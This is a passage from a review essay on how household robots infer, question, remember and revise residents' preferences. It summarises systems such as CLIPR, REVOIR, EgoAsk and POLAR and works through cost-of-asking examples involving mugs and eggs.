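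Rules also seem better than a raw transcript, since CLIPR beat GATE on all three datasets. But CLIPR still made the wrong choice more than half the time on Housekeep, and its results there varied widely between language models. The simulated user was also unusually easy to interview, because Claude Opus 4.6 played the part from a fixed list of preferences and was told not to invent others.

In a study with 30 people aged 18 to 30, CLIPR asked up to five questions at the start and then made choices in 55 scenarios, some of them in kitchens. It chose correctly in 84.0% of scenarios similar to its examples, compared with 69.5% for GATE and 61.4% for CIPHER. In less familiar scenarios, CLIPR's 87.3% was not significantly better than GATE's 85.3%. Participants rated CLIPR as less effortful and less frustrating, and 29 of the 30 agreed that its rules represented their preferences accurately.

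Besides the short conversation, CLIPR requires the user to accept or reject every decision and name the right option after a mistake. The datasets supplied this feedback in the simulations, but in a home the user might have to comment on every mug the robot puts away.

CLIPR also assumes that preferences don't change while it is in use. Its updates are designed to fix misunderstandings from the first conversation. If someone who has always wanted cold drinks started to prefer hot ones in November, a new rule in favour of hot drinks would fail on most of the decisions the person had already judged. CLIPR's check on revised rules might therefore reject the new rule even though it was now correct.

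### When a question is worth its cost

A robot that can ask good questions still has to decide whether to ask them. In an invented example, a robot is 70% sure that a clean mug belongs on the shelf. Interrupting the resident costs 1 point, and putting the mug in the wrong place costs 5, because she has to find it and move it. If the robot acts, the expected cost is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 points. A question costs 1 point if the answer is reliable, so the robot should ask. If it were 90% sure, acting would cost only 0.5 points and it should put the mug away. The general rule is to ask when

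probability of being right < 1 − (cost of a question ÷ cost of a mistake)

For the mug, this threshold is 0.80. It would be 0.50 if the penalty for a mistake were only 2 points, and 0.98 if the mistake were throwing out leftovers the resident wanted to keep, with a penalty of 50 points.

People don't always give a useful answer. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) accounts for this when a robot has failed at a task and must decide how to recover. The penalty is 1 point for a correct repair, 11 for a wrong one, and 3 for a question. The penalty formula implies that the person's answer is right 80% of the time, no help 15% of the time, and wrong 5% of the time. If the robot's diagnosis has a 40% chance of being right, the average penalty is 7.0 points for acting and 5.4 for asking. At 80%, it is 3.0 for acting and 4.8 for asking. The two are equal at 59%. If the penalty for a question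 is only 1 point, the robot should ask whenever it is less than 82% sure. If the penalty is 10 points, it should never ask.

*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) applies the same reasoning to a robot that can carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse. The robot loses 5 points for acting on an ambiguous instruction and 1 for asking about a clear one, so it should act only if the probability that the instruction is clear exceeds 5/6. If the instruction is either clear or unsafe, the threshold rises to 18/19, because the robot loses 20 points for carrying out an unsafe one.

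These thresholds work only if the robot's confidence is calibrated, meaning that it is right about eight times in ten when it is 80% sure. Asking a language model the same question ten times and counting the answers often produces a unanimous vote, even when the model is wrong. With two of the six model configurations Derner tested, a system that relied on these votes alone never carried out a clear instruction. CATWAY combines the votes with the model's ratings of ambiguity, feasibility and risk, then adjusts the result using household instructions with known answers. Its average penalty on new household instructions was 0.28 points, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for the main alternatives. In new settings, its advantage was significant in only about half the comparisons, so a robot calibrated in one place may be poorly calibrated in another. In these tests, small language models made the decisions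 in writing, and each decision required 11 model outputs.

### Questions that would change what the robot does

Uncertainty alone is a poor reason for a robot to ask the user a question, because the answer may not change what the robot does. Suppose it doesn't know whether the resident prefers the blue mug or the green one, and only the green one is clean. Her answer would remove the uncertainty, but the robot would bring the green mug either way.

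*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a system that judges a question by how much the answer would improve the result. REVOIR uses a language model to list several things the user might want. It simulates how the user would answer a question in each case, works out what the robot would do next, and estimates how satisfied the user would be. It asks only if the expected improvement exceeds the penalty for asking.

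On ADAPT, a benchmark of household tasks with personal preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about 6 percentage points better than a system that always asked, which suggests that more answers don't guarantee a better plan. A language model played the user in these tests too.

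Most methods for deciding when to ask assume that the interaction ends once the agent acts, but at home the resident can often correct the robot. If the penalty for making her move the mug is only 1.2 points, a robot that is 70% sure should put it on the shelf, with an expected penalty of 0.36, and wait to see if she objects. In a question-answering test that allowed corrections, REVOIR often found that asking first had no advantage. Other language models didn't adapt this way, and generally asked for less clarification as their reasoning effort increased.

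The calculation for the mug depends on whether the resident corrects the robot's mistakes. If she says nothing, the robot will repeat them. Suppose the robot is 90% sure where mugs go and will put away 20 of them. Acting without asking loses an average of 0.5 points if she corrects the first mistake, but up to 10 points if she never says anything. Asking once could therefore be worthwhile even though the robot is fairly confident, provided it remembers the answer.

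### Leaving things alone and offering suggestions

Collin and Ayub's system, APOLLO, can leave an object where it is if the user wouldn't want it put away in that room. They call this abstention, but the robot leaves the object because it predicts that the user would prefer this, not because it is unsure. It can make that prediction with complete confidence.

APOLLO passes the decision to a language model when its small model of the user's past arrangements rates the two most likely places as nearly equal, counting "unplaced" as a place. The table shows the results on Collin and Ayub's generated dataset.

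| Method | Correct when the object had a place | Correct when the object should be left alone | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model only | 30% | 22% | 25% |
| Small personal model only | 17% | 56% | 38% |
| APOLLO | 25% | 47% | 39% |

The combined system sent 57% of the objects to the language model but did only slightly better overall than the small model. The language model is also given the user's past arrangements, so it can interpret that evidence differently but can't add to it. If a user has put half her mugs in the cupboard and half on a hook, a second model has no better way to tell where the next one belongs. Consulting it avoids interrupting her but may leave the same uncertainty, which she could resolve immediately.

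*PARAssist* reduces the burden in a different way, by turning a vague request into a suggestion. Its robot watches which tasks a person does alone and which they hand over. A vision-language model rates each task on 15 demands, such as reaching overhead, bending down or remembering things. A simple statistical model then learns which demands the person tends to avoid. When the person says "help me with the laundry", the system generates up to ten possible tasks and scores each one:

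overall score = relevance to the situation × probability that the person would want help with it

The robot offers its best guesses as questions, such as "Do you want me to bring you a cup?", and the person picks one. Answering is easy, and a wrong guess doesn't lead to a wrong action.

The researchers filmed three scenarios, in which the person had previously asked for help with reaching high, bending down or lifting heavy things, respectively. They ran ten trials of each. At least one of the top two suggestions both matched the person's past requests and helped start the washing machine in nine of the reaching trials and all of the bending and lifting trials. Without the model of the person's preferences, neither suggestion involved the relevant movement in seven of the ten reaching trials and six of the ten lifting trials.

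The scenarios made the pattern very clear because the person never worked alone on tasks with the relevant demand and kept handing them to the robot. Real people might hand over heavy lifting because they are busy, or do it themselves because the robot is slow. Generating the suggestions took about a minute on average in each scenario, long enough that many people would already have started the washing machine. Less reasoning cut the time to 20 to 24 seconds but made the results less reliable. The researchers haven't yet tested the system with users outside their team.

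### Interpreting hints

*From Strangers to Assistants* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies a user who answers questions but gives only hints. GPT-4o plays a person with traits such as being very thirsty or having a sweet tooth, and chooses two or four items from a list of ten snacks. When the robot asks what to bring, the person might say "I want something sweet and crunchy." The traits stay the same over three episodes, so the robot can learn from earlier ones, but the person becomes less willing to talk with each episode.

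Before asking a question, the FAMER system reviews which items the user has confirmed, which traits it has inferred and what is still uncertain. It then asks about a specific item, such as a cupcake. It also stops considering actions that don't fit the wishes it has inferred. FAMER got the maximum score in nearly every episode and used fewer words than CoELA, an earlier system that could also talk to the user. CoELA sometimes misread hints and asked again about items it had already delivered. Removing either the inference about the user's wishes or the review before asking greatly reduced FAMER's performance.

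The scoring doesn't require much caution. With N items to find, each correct one adds 1/N to the score and each wrong one subtracts half as much, so bringing an uncertain item raises the expected score whenever it has more than a one in three chance of being right. By contrast, the robot needed to be 80% sure where to put the mug, because misplacing it lost 5 points. The simulated user is also strange because its instructions forbid it from directly naming what it wants. A real person who wanted juice would usually say so, though they might be vaguer about things they had never thought about.

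### How much asking people will tolerate

Wang and colleagues measure the burden of communication by the amount of text exchanged. *PACT* (2026) counts questions instead and combines them with accuracy in one score, Clarification Utility:

utility = accuracy ÷ (1 + average number of questions per step)

Such a score makes systems easy to compare, but it also sets how many mistakes a question must prevent to be worth asking. In an invented example, a robot puts away 20 objects. It is 95% sure about each of 15 objects and 60% sure about each of the other five. The next table compares three policies, assuming that the robot loses 1 point per question and 5 per mistake and that the resident always answers correctly.

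| The robot asks about | Expected mistakes | Questions | Total cost | Clarification Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.75 | 0 | 13.75 | 0.86 |
| The five doubtful objects | 0.75 | 5 | 8.75 | 0.77 |
| All 20 objects | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0.50 |

Asking about only the five doubtful objects gives the lowest total cost, and asking about everything gives the highest. Asking about everything also scores lowest on Clarification Utility, but never asking scores highest. A question raises this score only if its chance of preventing a mistake is greater than the current score. When the score is 0.86, asking about an object the robot has a 40% chance of getting wrong would not raise it. With the costs in this example, a 20% chance would be enough to justify asking.

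How many questions a robot should ask to avoid a mistake depends on the person and the moment. Someone cooking for guests may prefer a misplaced mug to an interruption, while for someone with poor eyesight a misplaced mug may be a serious problem. None of these studies measured this trade-off for real residents over days of use. Questions also don't necessarily save people time. Hu and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot that asked questions learned concepts better than one that only received lessons, but people didn't spend significantly less time teaching it. Participants also valued having control over the interaction. A household robot could give residents some of that control by saving its less urgent questions until they are ready.

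## Keeping and revising the estimate over weeks

Asking a question once is enough only if the robot can find the answer later. In most of the examples so far, the robot received its few observations all at once. In a home, they arrive one at a time over weeks, among thousands of unrelated ones. The robot has to store them, find the ones relevant to the task, attribute each to the right person, and decide when an old one no longer applies.

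### Remembering what people say

EgoAsk, built by Hu and colleagues, collects its knowledge as statements. The user does chores wearing smart glasses, and the robot sees what they see and asks about the objects they handle. It lists what it would need to know to help with an object and removes anything already in its memory. It then scores each remaining item from 0 to 2 for relevance to what the user is doing and from 0 to 2 for usefulness, multiplies the two scores, and asks about the item with the highest result. If the user replies that they only use a cup for water, EgoAsk links that person, that cup and water in its memory, and includes the restriction "only". If the user explicitly corrects this, EgoAsk updates the entry.

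Eighteen people tried this while tidying a laboratory furnished as a home. On a seven-point scale, they rated the burden of tracking what the robot still had to learn at 4.67 when they chose what to teach, 2.87 when the robot asked after the task and 2.72 when it asked during the task. They also had to think back less when it asked during the task than when it asked afterwards (3.56 against 5.33). Overall workload hardly differed, and 11 of the 18 liked EgoAsk best. One participant complained that the robot said it had remembered an answer without saying what it had remembered. The researchers supplied the objects and asked participants to treat them as their own, so participants may have made up some answers on the spot. The study didn't test whether the robot's help later improved.

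*Embodied Agents Meet Personalization* (2025) tests whether agents can use such statements later. Its benchmark, MEMENTO, has 438 simulated episodes in which an agent moves household objects. The user first gives a full instruction that includes a personal fact, such as which mug is their favourite. Later they ask for the same result in shorthand, with a similar object nearby as a distractor. The agent doesn't have to infer the preference from behaviour, and the five past episodes it receives always include the one it needs.

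OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 95.0% of the tasks with full instructions, 85.1% when it needed one memory, and 63.9% when it needed two. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 94.0%, 63.7% and 33.3%. These models date from 2024. They handled references to a single object well but did much worse with routines such as "my remote work setup", which involve several objects and places. They also relied on common sense. One agent put toys on a table in the TV room, although its memory contained the user's preference for the bench. Supplying more past episodes made performance worse.

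The paper attributes the drop with two memories to a failure to coordinate them, but part of the drop would be expected because a joint request can fail on either half. If GPT-4o failed on each half independently and as often as on a single request, it would complete 0.851 × 0.851 = 72% of joint requests. Every joint score is a multiple of 1/36, which suggests there were only 36 joint tasks, so the gap between 72% and its actual score of 63.9% amounts to about three tasks. All six models scored below their own estimates, but only Llama 3.1 70B scored far below, with 8.3% instead of 44%.

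Storing personal facts in a separate user profile, alongside the past episodes, improved results on both kinds of task. Replacing the episodes with summaries did not change GPT-4o's success rate, but it lowered the small Llama 3.1 8B's from 63.3% to 43.3%. The full episodes had also shown the model how to carry out a task.

*Personalizing Embodied Multimodal Large Language Model Agents over Long-term User Interactions* (Lee, Park and Lee, 2026) divides memory in a similar way. Its system, POLAR, keeps semantic and episodic memories about each object. Semantic memory holds short statements, for example that a backpack is the user's choice for weekends away. Episodic memory holds notes from earlier searches, such as which rooms weren't worth checking. When the user asks for something to take on a trip, POLAR finds the most similar statements, looks up the objects they describe, and reads the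 search notes before setting out. The user stated the personal facts in earlier requests, but POLAR still has to infer which fact a vague request refers to.

The researchers found that semantic memory retrieved the relevant information more often than a search through the original requests did. They measured episodic memory by the success rate in reaching the right object, which was 31.1% when the agent had only the earlier instructions. Adding the raw record of earlier searches raised the rate to 31.9%, using an ordinary summary instead raised it to 34.5%, and using episodic memory raised it to 36.2%.

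POLAR's advantage depended on the task. When one earlier request identified the object, GPT-5 found it 8.3% of the time without any history, 24.4% with raw past interactions and 24.5% with POLAR. When the user's habits had changed over time, it succeeded 4.6% of the time without history, 7.7% with raw interactions and 13.5% with POLAR. The raw history always included the relevant interaction among its 15, but a real robot couldn't count on that.

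### Remembering what the robot sees

A robot that only watches has to decide which observations to keep before it knows which will matter. *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?* (Wang and Srivastava, 2026) simulates households in which one resident falls ill for ten days, recovers, and later falls ill again. Some belongings move during the illness. For example, a glass is now usually by the bed. The robot answers questions about where objects are by checking up to three rooms. Nobody tells it about the illness, so it has to infer it from what it sees.

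The table shows how often the agent checked the right room first. The last two columns show how far this rate fell on the first day of each illness for objects that had changed rooms.

| What the robot keeps | First room right, overall | Drop, first illness | Drop, second illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past sightings, read by a language model | 85.2% | 47 points | 25 points |
| Past sightings and written notes | 85.6% | 57 points | 29 points |
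| A list of rooms for each object, newest first, with no language model | 82.1% | 59 points | 31 points |
| Written notes only | 77.0% | 51 points | 48 points |

The robots that kept their sightings did better when the illness returned, while the one that kept only notes hardly improved. When the researchers deleted all sightings from the first illness, the simple list lost all of its improvement and the language models lost part of theirs. The drops come from three households with 4 to 11 relevant questions on each of those days, so their direction is more reliable than their size. Some of the list's overall lead came from updating after every room. When it updated only at night, as the notes did, it was no better at choosing the first room.

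A week after the resident recovered, the note-writing systems held 426 notes that placed an object in a room it had moved to during the illness. None of the notes mentioned the illness. When the researchers told one system about it, the system correctly predicted where the resident's belongings would go, but in seven of eight runs a later revision removed any mention of the illness. The raw sightings take up less than 75 kilobytes a day, so designers have little reason to delete them to save space, though residents may not want a record of when they were ill.

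### Predicting a routine

Patel and Chernova (2022), in *Proactive Robot Assistance via Spatio-Temporal Object Modeling*, trained a neural network to predict where objects will be, so that a robot can fetch them before anyone asks. The network takes the time of day and every object's location, predicts the locations ten minutes later, and then uses the result to predict another ten minutes ahead. The researchers simulated five households from schedules and action sequences that people had supplied, and trained the network on 50 days from each.

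Predicting half an hour ahead, the network gave the right new location for 40.5% of the objects the resident was about to use, gave a wrong one for 3.8%, and missed the other 55.7%. The best earlier method got 29.4% right and 15.3% wrong. Patel and Chernova expect finding things in odd places to bother people more than a missed chance to help.

A follow-up, *Predicting Routine Object Usage for Proactive Robot Assistance* (Patel, Prakash and Chernova, 2023), made the simulated residents less regular, with cereal on some mornings and oatmeal on others. It also gave the robot labels for what the person was doing. The F-score was 0.57, compared with 0.43 for the earlier network. It was 0.97 for one resident's toothpaste, which came out at almost the same time every day, but only 0.43 for objects in the least regular activities. Letting the robot ask one question before each prediction raised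 that last score to 0.49. Many choices could not be predicted from anything the robot observed, so it could only guess from how often the person had chosen each option.

Even a perfect prediction of a routine would be weak evidence of a preference. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) includes a sample log in which someone takes out cereal and milk at 8:20 and puts them away at 8:40. This person may love cereal, have a train to catch or be finishing a large box. In each case, the robot can predict cereal again tomorrow and set the table correctly, but it would need to know the reason before deciding what to serve on a holiday or what to buy when the box is empty.

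Acting on the routine also weakens later evidence. Once the robot puts cereal on the table every morning, eating anything else requires a walk to the cupboard. Eating the cereal is then only weak evidence of a preference for it, like taking the nearby apple in the earlier fruit example. A robot that ignores its own role in placing the cereal there would greatly overestimate that evidence.

### Preferences that form during the choice

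The calculations so far assume that the resident has a preference before choosing. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published experiments that challenge this. In one pair of gambles, the safer gamble had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the riskier one had a one in three chance of winning $16 and a two in three chance of losing $2. Both are worth about $4 on average. When given such pairs, many people chose the safer gamble but demanded a higher price to give up the riskier one. In one experiment, nearly three-quarters of participants did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safer gamble.

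No fixed value for each gamble can explain both answers. If people construct preferences as they choose, as Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), their answers can depend on the form of the question. A household robot could get one answer by asking a resident to choose between two shelves for the mugs and the opposite answer by asking how much she would mind each. A robot that assumes the preference is a fixed number would treat the contradiction as random error and average the answers. Asking again wouldn't help, because the two forms could keep producing opposite answers. The robot would do better to record how it asked and rely on the form closest to the decision it has to make.

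A constructed preference may also depend on what the robot has already done. If it unpacks a new resident's kitchen and puts the mugs by the kettle, she may come to prefer them there. Her later choices would then seem to confirm the robot's original guess.

The marketing scholar Itamar Simonson argued in *Will I Like a "Medium" Pillow?* (2008) that researchers had overemphasized preference construction. Their experiments concentrated on how the set of options or the wording of a question sways a choice, where construction is easiest to find. He argued that people also have inherent preferences, which don't depend on the choice in front of them and may lie dormant until they experience the right thing. Someone may not know whether they like a medium-firm pillow until they sleep on one.

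On this view, a robot can reasonably treat a preference as a stable quantity, but past behaviour may not reveal it. A resident who has never kept her mugs by the kettle hasn't rejected the idea. The robot may learn more from keeping them there for a week than from asking her, although the trial can't show whether she already had the preference or formed it that week. Preference construction is probably a bigger problem in the first days after someone moves in than when they have used the same shelf every day for years.

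### Telling a changed preference from noise

Settled preferences can also change, which CLIPR's rules, for example, did not allow for. *AdaHome* (2026) tests a smart-home assistant on stable preferences, temporary departures from them and permanent switches. A departure and a switch look the same on the day they begin.

One solution is to give old evidence less weight. In an invented example, a robot sees a resident put her eggs in the pantry once a week for ten weeks, and then she starts using the fridge. As before, the robot's prior probability for the fridge is 0.80, weighted as one observation. It can count all sightings equally or multiply the weight of every earlier sighting by 0.7 each week. The table shows the robot's probability that the next eggs will go in the fridge.

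| Weeks in the fridge so far | All sightings count equally | Older sightings fade |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.70 |

With fading, the robot predicts the fridge after two weeks of finding eggs there instead of ten, but it can never become very sure of anything. The weights of all its sightings add up to at most 1 ÷ (1 − 0.7), or 3.3, so even after years of finding eggs in the pantry, it would give the fridge a probability of 0.18.

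The robot could instead estimate the probability that her preference has changed. Suppose someone who prefers the pantry still uses the fridge one week in ten, someone who has switched uses it nine weeks in ten, and the chance of a switch is 1 in 50 each week. The probability that she has switched is then 0.16 after one week of fridge use, 0.65 after two and 0.95 after three. The robot can also keep its old observations in case she switches back. But it has to assume all three rates, and it would also reach 0.95 if she used the fridge for three weeks only because of a heatwave.

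In Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), *An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory*, a robot learns one person's breakfast routine at a desk, mainly by inference from video. Each night a vision-language model revises a written description of the routine's phases and the help that suits each one. Over five days, the time the system took to identify the right help fell from about five seconds to one. The researchers then changed the routine, for example by replacing cereal with vitamins. On the first day of the new routine, the system did worse with its old memory than with no memory. After one revision, it did about as well as with a memory built from scratch, but with an unrevised copy it continued to do worse than with none. Revising the memory this quickly helps when a change is lasting, but it could be a mistake if the person had just run out of cereal.

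An agent can learn a user's preferences faster from corrections than from watching. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* with 40 users simulated by a language model, and changed the users' preferences partway through. The users stated their preferences either when the agent asked before acting or when they corrected it afterwards. The table shows the agent's success on new household tasks after it had learned the original preferences, and again after it had a chance to learn the new ones.

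| How the agent learned | Original preferences | New preferences |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% |
| Questions before acting | 54.1% | 35.7% |
| Corrections after acting | 67.9% | 68.3% |
| Both | 70.5% | 68.8% |

After the preferences changed, an agent that could only ask questions did worse than one with no memory. It rarely asked because its notes left it confident about the old preferences. The agent without memory improved from 32.3% to 44.8%, so the new preferences were evidently easier to guess, and the scores before and after the change aren't directly comparable.

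Liang and colleagues also prove that an agent that is never uncertain and gets no corrections can keep making mistakes indefinitely. With corrections, it makes about one mistake each time the user's preference changes. The proof assumes that the user corrects that mistake and that the correction reveals the new preference. A resident who moves the eggs back without saying anything gives the robot less information.

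A test of adaptation also needs users whose preferences don't change, because otherwise a system could score well by discarding its memory after every unexpected observation. In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), a paper on chat assistants, about one in ten simulated users has stable preferences. The rest change by different amounts and vary in how openly they show it.

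### Homes with several residents

In a shared home, an apparent change in preference may only mean that someone else put the shopping away. Suppose one resident puts eggs in the pantry nine times in ten and another puts them in the fridge nine times in ten. If they shop equally often and the robot pools their actions, it will see an even split and conclude that neither has a preference. If the first resident does three-quarters of the shopping, 70% of the eggs will go in the pantry. With β at 1, that fits a single person who values the pantry 0.85 points more than the fridge, but the first resident actually favors the pantry by 2.2 points and the second favors the fridge by the same amount. The pooled estimate depends on how much of the shopping each resident does and doesn't show that they disagree.

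Separate records for each resident solve this only if the robot knows who did what. If the two shop equally often and the robot credits one box in five to the wrong person, the first resident will seem to use the pantry 74% of the time instead of 90%, and her preference will look about half as strong as it is. Wang and Srivastava's simulated robot sees which residents are in a room when it looks, but the person standing by the fridge may not be the one who filled it. Some movements of objects reflect no resident's preference, so *Personalized and Robust Proactive Robot Assistance with Uncertainty-Guided LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds disturbances by toddlers and pets to Patel and colleagues' data.

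Even with a correct estimate for each person, the robot still has to decide where the eggs go. *MAP* (2025) has a language model look up every resident's stated preferences and schedule and check them for conflicts. In its care-home scenario, the robot serves residents with conflicting needs in alphabetical order, which is predictable but ignores how much each person minds waiting.

*Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) weighs people's reasons instead. In one example, a caregiver wants a robot to repeat a set of frailty tests because its measurements are sometimes poor, but the person in its care doesn't want to spend the time. The robot gives each argument a strength and can add arguments from its own observations. In one case it planned to repeat the tests, then detected an imbalance during the standing test and decided not to. To use this method for the eggs, the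 robot would have to ask both residents for their reasons, because it can't see those reasons in the contents of the fridge.
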